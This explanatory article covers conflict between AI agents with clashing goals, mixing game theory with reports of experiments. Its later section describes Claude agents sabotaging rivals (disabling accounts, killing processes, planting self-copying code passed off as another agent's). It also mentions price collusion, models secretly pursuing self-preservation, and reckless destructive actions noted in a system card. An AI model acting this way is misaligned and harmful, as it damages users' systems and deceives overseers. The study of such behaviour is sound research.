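# Conflict between AI systems with different goals: causes, human influence and long-run outcomes

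## What counts as a conflict between AI systems

A conflict between AI systems is a failure by systems with different goals to reach an outcome that all of them would have preferred, or at least accepted at no loss. The systems that matter here are AI agents, which pursue assigned goals by taking actions over many steps with little supervision. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Companies already sell agents that deal with outsiders for their principals. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several, including Pine AI, which disputes bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and 11x.ai, which runs outbound sales for sales staff. When a procurement agent negotiates with a vendor, the vendor may well have an agent too.

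### Two agents on one server

Suppose two companies share a server, and each has an agent, A or B, that sends computing jobs to the server. An agent can hold back and send a job only when there is room, or it can flood the server with requests to get ahead in the queue. The table shows the hours each company loses to delay as negative numbers, with A's company first.

| | B holds back | B floods |
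|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A floods** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A's company loses one hour when A also holds back and none when A floods. If B floods, A's company loses three hours when A holds back and two when A floods. Flooding is therefore better for A's company whatever B does, and the same is true for B's company. So both agents flood, and each company loses two hours, though it would have lost only one if both agents had held back.

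This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs, but not the server example, come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). Mutual flooding is the only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. It is also off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no change can help one party without hurting another. Mutual restraint is on the frontier, as are the two outcomes in which only one party floods, since any move away from 0, −3 leaves A's company worse off.

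Clifton classes the prisoner's dilemma as a social dilemma. In every social dilemma, a player does better when both cooperate than when both defect, when only that player cooperates, or when the two take turns exploiting each other. Players may still be tempted to defect out of greed, fear or both. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Either alone would be enough to create a dilemma, and in the server example each is worth one hour.

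The two companies are in a mixed-motive interaction, meaning that their goals partly agree and partly clash. Both lose if the server jams, but each would like to be first in line. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such cases in the broad middle between pure common interest and pure conflict of interest, and argues that pure conflicts are rare. The great majority of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can play contain some common interest, and adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to cooperate. If that is right, the parties to most disputes between agents have something they could all lose.

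*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an experiment similar to the shared server example. Agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes this to similar agents making the same choice at the same time. The paper doesn't give payoffs, so the case resembles the dilemma but isn't a clean test of it.

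### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Some failures among agents involve no clash of goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by what goals the agents have and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two copies were supposed to clear the road but failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

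Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals differ, whereas collusion is cooperation that somebody has good reason not to want, usually because it harms a third party. Price collusion, for example, is a success for the sellers. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that when German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017 on, margins rose by 28% in markets with only two stations. Anthropic also saw collusion in a pricing game. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents with no direct channel used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

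Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that falls short of the Pareto frontier, which they acknowledge is wider than the everyday sense of a fight. A war qualifies because the sides destroy part of what they could have divided (the bargaining model makes this exact). An emptied fishing ground also qualifies, because every boat would have caught more over the years if all of them had fished less. Neither case requires hostility, and both have the structure of the bottom right corner of the server table. Clifton uses the term "cooperation failures" for nearly the same set of outcomes. Standard examples are arms races and carried-out threats, since whoever carries out a threat usually gives up something to do the harm.

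There is evidence that language models can fail in the fishing case too. In a study summarised by Hammond and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 models manage a shared lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Those models are now more than two years old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

A drawback of the wide definition is that it leaves out divisions that may be unfair but waste nothing. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) raises the possibility that the agents of well-resourced users will monopolise scarce goods such as appointment slots. If every slot is taken, nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so by the Pareto test there is no conflict. The same is true of the corner of the table where one company loses three hours and the other none. The test detects only waste,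 and fairness has to be judged separately. A clash of goals is also not enough to make a conflict, since two agents that haggle over a price and then close the deal have opposed interests throughout but may waste nothing.

### Where clashing goals come from

AI systems' goals can conflict because their principals disagree, because someone accidentally gave them incompatible instructions, or because a system's goals have diverged from what any human wanted. Distinguishing these causes is useful because their remedies differ.

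Take disagreement between principals first. The hours in the server table are the companies' own hours, and the example contains no defect in either agent. Each does exactly what a loyal agent should, and the result is still the worst joint outcome in the table. Training A to serve its company more faithfully changes none of the numbers. What would change A's choice is some concern for the other side. Suppose A counts every hour that B's company loses as a fraction *w* of an hour lost by its own:

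- If B holds back, restraint costs A 1 + *w* and flooding costs 3*w*.
- If B floods, restraint costs A 3 and flooding costs 2 + 2*w*.

In both cases, restraint is the better choice only when *w* is above one half, meaning that A gives its rival's hours more than half the weight it gives its own principal's. Few companies seem likely to pay for that. They could instead change the payoffs, for instance with a binding agreement or a fee for each request, but restraint would again depend on something other than loyalty.

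Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, in which an agent does what its principal intends, from "horizontal" coordination among principals whose preferences all count. Alignment research works mainly on the vertical kind. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) reaches a similar result in a formal model of many AI systems acting for many humans, where good outcomes require both control of the agents and cooperation between them. A principal that owns all the agents can settle any dispute itself. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, starts from the fact that no such authority exists once there are several principals. The principals have to agree, or have already chosen a rule or an arbiter.

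A more mundane kind of conflict comes from incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language, and told none of them about the others. The set-up imitated something the company had seen in real use. No principal stood to gain from the conflict, and a human who had read all three instructions could have ended it with one message. A single agent can face the same difficulty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have a claim on what it does.

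The remaining source of conflict is an agent with goals of its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives self-preservation as an example of a goal that a model might come to pursue in secret, though nobody explicitly instilled it. The paper also considers language models that supervise other language models and could be deceived by them. Loyalty would help in these cases, so better alignment is the natural remedy. In practice, the source of a conflict may be hard to identify, because two agents that block each other look much the same from outside whether their owners disagree, their owners made a mistake, or the agents have developed their own goals.

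### What "partly controlled by humans" means

In all three cases, humans are behind the agents and have some control over them. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe this relationship as delegation, which depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what it should do. Control, in their narrow sense, is keeping or regaining command of a situation when the other two have failed, for example by shutting the system down.

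Humans partly control an agent when they choose its goal and may watch it and intervene, but do not choose each move. For example, a company can tell its agent to finish the night's jobs by six, read the log and cut the power, but it cannot approve each request when the agent sends 30 a second. The amount of oversight varies, and an owner who never opens the log has the right to intervene but will not notice a reason to.

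Intervention also depends on the agent being corrigible, meaning willing to be corrected or switched off by the humans in charge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes corrigibility from submissiveness, which is a readiness to follow anyone's instructions, even malicious ones. According to the paper, designing agents that are corrigible to legitimate authority but still resist misuse is an unsolved problem. Even a perfectly corrigible agent accepts correction only from its own side. A's company can order A to hold back but cannot order B to, and if B keeps flooding, the order raises A's company's loss from two hours to three.

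### How the concern developed

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the long-run version of the problem a "multipolar scenario". The chapter summary *Superintelligence 17* explains that in such a scenario no single agent takes over the world, and that predicting what happens also requires information about how the agents interact.

Three documents from 2020 made this a research subject. In January, Clifton, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, set out an agenda for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among very powerful AI systems. Clifton questions whether a world with one dominant actor would be safer, even though that actor would have no rivals left to fight. In June, Critch and Krueger argued that a world with one human and one powerful system would not stay that way for long, because other people would seek a share in the system and its makers would have reason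 to sell copies. They were unsure whether humans could then coordinate by ordinary means. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed 14 years after scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer, as a reason for hope. Their example of failure is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock-market collapse that they trace to trading algorithms with competing owners. In December, Dafoe and colleagues argued for a separate field of "cooperative AI".

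*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a forum essay that examines these arguments one by one, found little compelling explanation of why many AI systems, each aligned with its user, would cause a catastrophe. One reader replied that the flash crash was a weak example and that times when states came close to nuclear war would be better ones. Another argued that this was a governance problem and not a reason to change technical alignment research. The essay's doubt seems fair about catastrophe, but it is a much weaker objection to claims about harmful conflict on an ordinary scale, such as a jammed queue.

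### The course, the pattern and the direction

People who disagree about whether such conflicts are predictable often have different predictions in mind. They may mean predicting the exact course of a conflict (which agent makes which move, and when), the typical pattern (how often conflicts of a certain kind end in a certain way), or the long-run direction (such as which kinds of agent become common and whether power spreads or becomes concentrated). Critch and Krueger's warning that interaction effects "might be difficult to anticipate in detail" is about the exact course, while Bostrom's question was about the long-run direction.

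The game of Chicken shows that the pattern of outcomes over many meetings can be predictable even when the course of any one meeting is not. Two drivers head for each other, and each may swerve or drive on. In Clifton's version, both score 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. In one equilibrium, each driver picks at random and drives on one time in ten, which gives swerving and driving on the same expected score, −0.1. A crash then happens once in a hundred meetings on average. An observer who knew all this could forecast about ten crashes in a thousand meetings, but not which meetings would end in one. Chicken also has two other equilibria, in which one particular driver always swerves and nobody crashes. The pattern can therefore be uncertain too, because the scores alone do not determine which of the three equilibria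 the drivers will settle into.

Experiments can help answer questions that the payoffs leave open. Anthropic ran its clash over the Python program 120 times with each model it tested. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. The pattern is clear, but it comes from one task and one developer's models, and the results changed a lot between model generations.

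The long-run direction depends on factors outside any single run. If the companies on the shared server keep renewing whichever agent loses them the fewest hours, agents that flood the server may spread regardless of what happens on any one night. Flooding may no longer give any advantage if the companies pay for a common scheduler instead.

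## Why agents fight when a deal would leave both better off

If the two companies on the shared server could bind their agents to hold back, each would save an hour a night. In most fights, both sides could similarly lose less by making a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war even when their leaders are rational and take the losses from war into account. Little in his model is specific to states. It assumes two parties that want the same good, can estimate their odds of winning and lose something by fighting. Economists explain costly trials in much the same way.

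### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a good worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fight costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Now suppose they split the good instead, and A gets a share *x*:

- A does better than by fighting if *x* is more than *p* − *a*.
- B does better if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means that *x* is less than *p* + *b*.

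Any share for A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better for both sides than fighting. This bargaining range is *a* + *b* wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting (it is narrower if one end would fall below 0 or above 1).

Fearon illustrates this with a dispute over $100 in which each side has an even chance of winning and a war costs each side $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both gain from any split that gives each side at least $31. Some familiar explanations of war therefore don't explain why the two sides would fight. Expecting to gain from war isn't enough, because both sides here expect to gain and would still do better with a deal. The lack of a higher authority to stop them isn't enough either, because it leaves them equally free to settle.

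The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the good can be divided finely. Under those conditions, rational parties can still fail to settle because one knows something the other doesn't, or because they can't commit to keeping a deal. Fearon allows that indivisible goods could be a third cause, but finds this less convincing. Hammond and colleagues' catalogue of multi-agent risks also separates information asymmetries from problems of commitment and trust.

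### When one side knows more than the other

Suppose A and B are competing for a good worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, and only A knows which. B makes one final offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A strong A (0.8) can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight, and a weak A (0.4) can expect 40 − 10 = 30. If A accepts any offer that matches what it expects from fighting, B need only consider offering 30 or 70.

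| B offers A | B gets if A is strong | B gets if A is weak | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 (deal) | 30 (deal) | 30 |
| 30 | 10 (fight) | 70 (deal) | 40 |

B does better on average by offering 30, so half the cases end in a fight. A deal could have avoided all of these fights, because when A is strong, any split that gives A between 70 and 90 leaves both sides better off than fighting. If A got 80, each side would be 10 better off. B still hasn't made a mistake, since it knows it will have to fight half the time and finds the risk worth taking.

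If fighting costs enough, the low offer is no longer worth the risk. Suppose a fight costs each side *c*. The safe offer is then 80 − *c*, which leaves B with 20 + *c*. The low offer is 40 − *c*, which leaves B with 60 + *c* if A is weak and, after a fight, 20 − *c* if A is strong. That averages 40 whatever *c* is. Once *c* reaches 20, the safe offer leaves B with at least as much on average, so B has no reason to gamble. B's choice also depends on how likely it thinks A is to be strong. With the cost back at 10, B would make the safe offer if it thought that probability was above two thirds.

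A strong A can't convince B of its strength just by saying so, because a weak A would make the same claim, since being believed would raise its share from 30 to 70. Fearon proves a version of this for a model with many possible types of opponent. As long as the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random, announcements that have no consequences of their own change neither the demand nor the risk of war. A claim is informative only if making it has a downside that a weaker party would be unwilling to accept. States can mobilise troops, for example, but that may itself make war more likely.

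In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to sound tough whether or not it meant to fight. A strong party sometimes prefers to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that might have spoiled the plan.

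AI agents could easily face both difficulties. Their abilities are hard to measure from outside, so a rival has reason to doubt a developer's claims about them. An agent that has found a flaw in a rival's software may be unable to prove it without helping the rival fix it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Agents can also fail to settle when they know everything about each other. In the server dilemma, the companies have no hidden information, but each would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back, and nothing prevents it from doing so. Fearon calls such cases commitment problems and describes several kinds that arise between states.

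An advantage to striking first can leave no deal that both sides would keep. Suppose the good is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10. A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first, but only 0.4 if B does. A will therefore keep the peace only for a share of at least 60. B wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first, so it needs at least 50. Together they need 110, but there is only 100 to divide. In general, no split is safe from attack when striking first rather than second improves A's odds by more than *a* + *b*, the combined cost of fighting as a fraction of the good's value. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but at least one side would be tempted to break any of them. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would keep, which makes ignorance about the other side more dangerous.

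Shifts in power seem to matter more. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a fight this year takes both. Each side loses 10 if they fight. A's chance of winning is 0.2 now but will be 0.8 next year. If B waits, A can demand 90 next year, because a fight would then be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to B. Even if A gives up everything this year, B gets 110 in total. By attacking now, B can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.

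So B attacks, and A is left with an average of 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would have been better off with 40 for A and 160 for B over the two years. But B gets its 160 only if A settles for 40 or less next year, when it could demand 90, and B has no reason to believe that it will. B can foresee the peace it would have to accept, and that is reason enough to attack now, even if it expects no attack next year and judges A's intentions correctly. According to Fearon, German leaders reasoned partly this way about the growth of Russian power before 1914.

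*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states competing to build advanced AI. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war and that commitment problems are the more important source of it. The comparison is plausible, because the abilities of AI systems can rise quickly and in jumps, and a state that expects its rival to pull ahead is in B's position. It is harder to say whether the expected shift would be large enough. The result above depends on A's odds rising from 0.2 to 0.8. If they rose only to 0.3, B would have no reason to attack, because A could compensate B this year.

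A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A damaging war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. AI agents might have similar disputes over computing capacity, since the agent that gets more of it may be stronger in the next dispute.

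Goods that cannot be divided are less of an obstacle than they seem. Two princes cannot share the Spanish throne, but in principle they could take turns, draw lots, or have one pay the other to withdraw. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. If a draw fails to settle the matter, it is probably because the loser would refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem. Most of what today's agents compete for is easier to handle than a throne. For example, agents cannot split an appointment slot, but an agent can pay for it or take the next one.

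### Two ideas of a fair split

The bargaining range usually contains many deals, and agents may disagree about which to choose even if each is trying to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two companies that separately train negotiating agents on different principles of fairness.

In one game, two players each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. An agent designed to maximise the total chooses Bach, because 5 is more than 4. An agent designed to do the best it can for the worse-off player chooses Stravinsky, because 2 is more than 1. When these two agents meet, they choose different concerts and both get nothing. Under a third principle, maximising the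 product of the two payoffs, the players would choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see.

None of these principles favours an agent because of who it is, so neither agent can accuse the other of simple greed. The difficulty comes from the lopsided payoffs. If one outcome gave the first agent 3 and the second 2, and the other outcome gave the reverse, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial principle.

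Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning algorithms and four games. Two of the games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate, and agents that had trained separately usually found it. The other two had several ways to cooperate, and separately trained agents did somewhat worse in them even when they followed the same principle, and much worse when they followed different ones. In a game about collecting coins, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's attempt at a more equal split for cheating and punished it. These agents were small, purpose-built learners, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens with agents built on language models.

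An agent that can follow more than one principle avoids most of these failures, but it can be exploited. Suppose the first player in the concert example would accept either the larger total or the more equal split, while the second insists on equality. Both then go to Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 when it might have had 4. An agent that expects adaptable partners therefore has a reason to be stubborn.

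### Threats and races to commit

Threats exploit the same willingness to give way. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. In both, a party says it will do something harmful unless the other complies. Carrying out a warning would hurt only the other party, while carrying out a threat would hurt both.

Suppose agent B can wipe a data set worth 50 to A's company, at a cost of 5 to B's own company. B demands 30 to leave the data alone. If A is sure that B will act, paying 30 is better than losing 50. But if A refuses, B saves 5 by doing nothing, so A has good reason to doubt the threat and refuse. The extortion works only if B can bind itself to carry out the threat. The power to make binding promises, which would have prevented the fight over next year's division, makes the threat believable in this case. A can use the same power to protect itself. If A can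 bind itself never to pay, and B knows this, B gains nothing by making the demand.

The outcome therefore depends on who commits first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can draw agents into a race to commit. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how they came to face them. He calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards", because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and will themselves give in to any threat they believe. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins against an opponent of this kind. If both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

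Committing "first" can mean committing before learning of the rival's commitment, as well as committing earlier in time. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it and lose. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before learning much about the other side, or even thinking much about the problem. Kokotajlo notes that all such agents would benefit if everyone waited and learned more, yet each benefits from committing early. He imagines two systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad ability at or above the human level. Both resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than one's share under the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses a different formula for fairness. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war.

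One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that a machine could make a lifelong commitment by altering its own code, and could convince others of it more easily than a person can. Some systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and a system that expects to deal with few other powerful agents has less of a reputation to protect. He adds that people do make brutal threats where there is no authority over them. He says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. His argument also depends on agents reasoning in the narrow way he describes, and it is unclear whether developers will build many agents like that.

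### Would very capable agents avoid all this?

Agents much more capable than today's might escape these traps because they could inspect each other's code or prove what they intend to do. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series of posts, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give two possible reasons AGIs might still get into conflicts that harm humans. Either the conflict isn't harmful by the AGIs' own standards, or the AGIs gained the abilities that let them fight without the abilities they needed to avoid fighting.

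Transparency can't prevent a conflict that does the agents themselves no harm. If an agent's instructions give no weight to its principal's legal fees, it has no reason of its own to avoid a lawsuit, and reading its code would only confirm this. Similarly, a human leader may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, a case that Fearon deliberately leaves out of his model.

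There is also reason to doubt that the ability to prove one's intentions will come early. Today's AI agents run on large neural networks, and nobody can reliably predict what a network will do in a dispute by examining its numbers, as one might by reading a ten-line program. If agents could prove their intentions, the effect would vary considerably from one cause of conflict to another.

Private information is the easiest cause of fighting to remove. In the earlier example, suppose a strong A can prove that its chance of winning is 0.8. B can then offer 71, which is better for A than the 70 it expects from fighting, and B keeps 29 instead of the 10 it expects from a fight. If A is weak, it has no such proof and gets 30. They never fight, and B's average rises from 40 to 49.5.

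This works only if showing the proof doesn't weaken A. Suppose A's strength is knowing a flaw in B's defences, and revealing it to B would cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. A fight would then be worth only 50 to A, and B could offer just 50. A therefore does better by keeping the flaw secret and fighting, which is worth 70. If B could bind itself in advance to give A 71 for the proof, A would do better to reveal it, so the remaining obstacle is whether B can make that commitment.

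Readable code helps with commitment too. Two programs that can read each other could each hold back on the server on condition that the other does, which removes the temptation to cheat. But the agents can then disagree over terms. A's program could hold back only 55 nights in a hundred, and only on condition that B's holds back every night. B's company would then lose an average of 1.9 hours a night, and A's only 0.55. B would still have a reason to accept, because its company loses two hours a night when both agents flood the server. B's program could equally set the reverse terms. The agents now have a bargaining problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and they can fail to reach a deal there as well.

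Promises about next year are harder to secure by reading an agent's code, because the code shows only what the present agent would do. If A's company can replace its agent in January, B learns little about next year by reading the current agent's code in December. Indivisible goods cause less trouble, since agents that can inspect a lottery and commit to its result have little reason to fight over a single slot.

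Transparency helps least when agents disagree about what is fair. The agents that Stastny and colleagues trained already fully knew each other's payoffs, and they still failed to agree. If they had also read each other's principles, each would have learned why the other was refusing to agree, but they would still have had to decide who should concede.

Transparency could make commitment races worse, because a commitment only works if the other side learns of it. One reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold can't be swayed by seeing the other driver throw out the steering wheel. So agents may sometimes do better by avoiding learning what the other side has committed to. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a similar method for artificial superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than humans,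 in which each would avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to a narrower claim, that the method could keep slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

According to another reply to Kokotajlo, only foolish agents would be caught in such a race. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and the first thinks $5 each is fair. The second demands $6 and has committed to accepting nothing less. The first can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing early. The first agent doesn't need to know who committed first, or to punish the other beyond sometimes refusing.

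This policy works well against a calculating bully, but less well when two agents sincerely disagree about what is fair. If the second agent believes $6 is its fair share, about one meeting in six still ends with both getting nothing. Other readers objected that a rival could use the same policy against the first agent, refusing more often the further the first agent's idea of fairness was from its own. Each policy is designed to make the other side adjust, and it is not obvious why all capable agents would settle on the same one. Another participant, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, reported little progress towards a general solution.

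The post's author agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well, and he expected AGIs to become at least as good at cooperating as people are. He still worried about the systems that people will actually build. Some might follow a textbook theory and give the best response to whatever the other side has done, and others might pick up human habits of giving in to threats. Skill at other tasks may not help systems much in these cases, and developers could fix an agent's commitments before it can judge them.

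## How incompatible instructions turn into sabotage or a truce

In a code-rewriting experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of one Claude model attacked one another, although nobody had asked them to compete. They didn't know about one another, and their instructions were incompatible, so at most one could finish its task. The experiment shows what agents do when their instructions conflict and whether they can reach a settlement by themselves.

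### Three agents and one program

The program was a backend, the part of an online service that users don't see, written in Python. One agent had to convert it to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could reach. They had administrator rights on the shared machine, so they could remove one another's access. They had no built-in way to talk to each other, but they could leave messages in files and in the notes attached to code changes. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

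The agents could have made a deal instead of fighting. Suppose each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning control of the program by fighting, and the fight also wastes its user's time and damages files. A random draw would give each agent the same chance without that harm. The agents could also have stopped and asked the humans which language they wanted.

### From interference to retaliation

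The agents first noticed that something kept interfering with their work. According to Anthropic, every model it tested quickly assumed that the others were doing this on purpose. The agents then sabotaged their rivals while protecting their own work. They disabled rivals' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly found and stopped rivals' processes, and planted harmful code that looked as if it belonged to another agent. Some of this code copied itself, and the attacks became more aggressive over time. The agents' written reasoning shows that they sometimes planned the deception. One Opus 4.6 agent intended to pass its own version of the program off as a rival's, so that the rival's defences would leave it alone.

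The agents were wrong about each other's intentions, since each was only carrying out an ordinary instruction. They also had little evidence of hostility at the start. Both a saboteur and a colleague with a different instruction would overwrite an agent's work, so the overwriting alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

Retaliation then becomes evidence of sabotage. Suppose agent B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a saboteur, and then finds that A has shut down B's program. B estimates that a saboteur would do this 80% of the time and an innocent colleague 10%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, B should now put the chance that A is a saboteur at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%.

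But A may have shut the program down only because it mistook B for a saboteur. Allowing for this, B might estimate that an innocent but alarmed colleague would shut it down 60% of the time. The chance that A is a saboteur is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or 13%. An agent that ignores how its own conduct looks to others will become much more suspicious on the same evidence, and will probably retaliate more strongly. States in a crisis can escalate in the same way when each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

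Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher at Black Hills Information Security, expects similar trouble outside the laboratory. He argues in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

Claude models don't distrust everyone, however. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between options such as routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The weaker models were too slow to suspect a source that reported to them directly, although in the migration experiment they had been too quick to suspect an unseen party that disrupted their work. The two tasks differ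 in many ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it counts against explaining the fighting by a general tendency towards paranoia.

### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: an agent locks its rivals out, for example by disabling their accounts or removing their access rights.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up and refuse to take any further part.
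- Truce: all the agents agree to a resolution, either by standing down or by some other method.
- No settlement: the four hours run out first.

Passivity is less destructive than a lockout, but it leaves whichever agent persists longest in control of the program. An agent that expects its rivals to give up has a reason to hold out, just as a driver in the game of Chicken has a reason to keep going against someone who always swerves.

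Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120). Dozens of the older models' episodes were still unresolved after four hours, whereas most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable line, settled within two hours. If the episodes were independent, Mythos 5's true truce rate is unlikely to be below about 94%, so chance can't explain the gap between it and the older models.

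In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had been acting on conflicting instructions rather than out of hostility. They apologised in files or in notes on their code changes, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity while it had behaved badly.

An episode that ends in a truce may still have involved force. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary on the experiment, stresses that these episodes count as truces too. The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a Mythos 5 agent locked out a rival before the truce. Such a lockout could matter a great deal to a company if its service went down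 for an hour before the agents made peace.

### Why capability alone doesn't bring restraint

Anthropic says that more capable models are not automatically better at making peace. Its main evidence is that Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict. A model that is good at carrying out plans can also use force sooner and more effectively. In the bargaining model, technical skill raises an agent's expected gain from fighting, which gives it less reason to settle.

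Recognizing that its rivals might have an innocent explanation did not always stop an agent from considering force either. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing its rivals' access and noted that this might harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against the prospect of an endless struggle that would make the service unusable.

Anthropic suspects that a peaceful outcome depends on whether each model consistently considers what the others are thinking and how they will react. It blames the most misaligned behaviour in the experiment on the failure of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to do this. It suspects that the outcome also depends on whether an agent stops when it should. Developers want agents to overcome obstacles without supervision but to defer to a human when instructions are ambiguous. An agent that has learned to persist may treat a rival's program as one more obstacle.

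Other tests of Mythos 5 also suggest that making truces and avoiding harmful actions are separate traits. The model had the best record of truces but was not the most restrained in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model in June, rates Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 on broad measures of alignment and slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. It also reports that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In some of these cases, evidence from inside the network indicates that the model is aware that it is overstepping.

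Still, the migration experiment doesn't establish how capability and restraint are related. It covers only a handful of models, which differ in training as well as ability. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained by June 2026, and it also made peace most reliably, so the final outcomes alone are consistent with the view that capability helps. Training could also explain the result, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it specifically taught Mythos 5 to cooperate with other agents. The lockouts show that capability isn't sufficient for restraint, but it may still contribute.

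### The tournament

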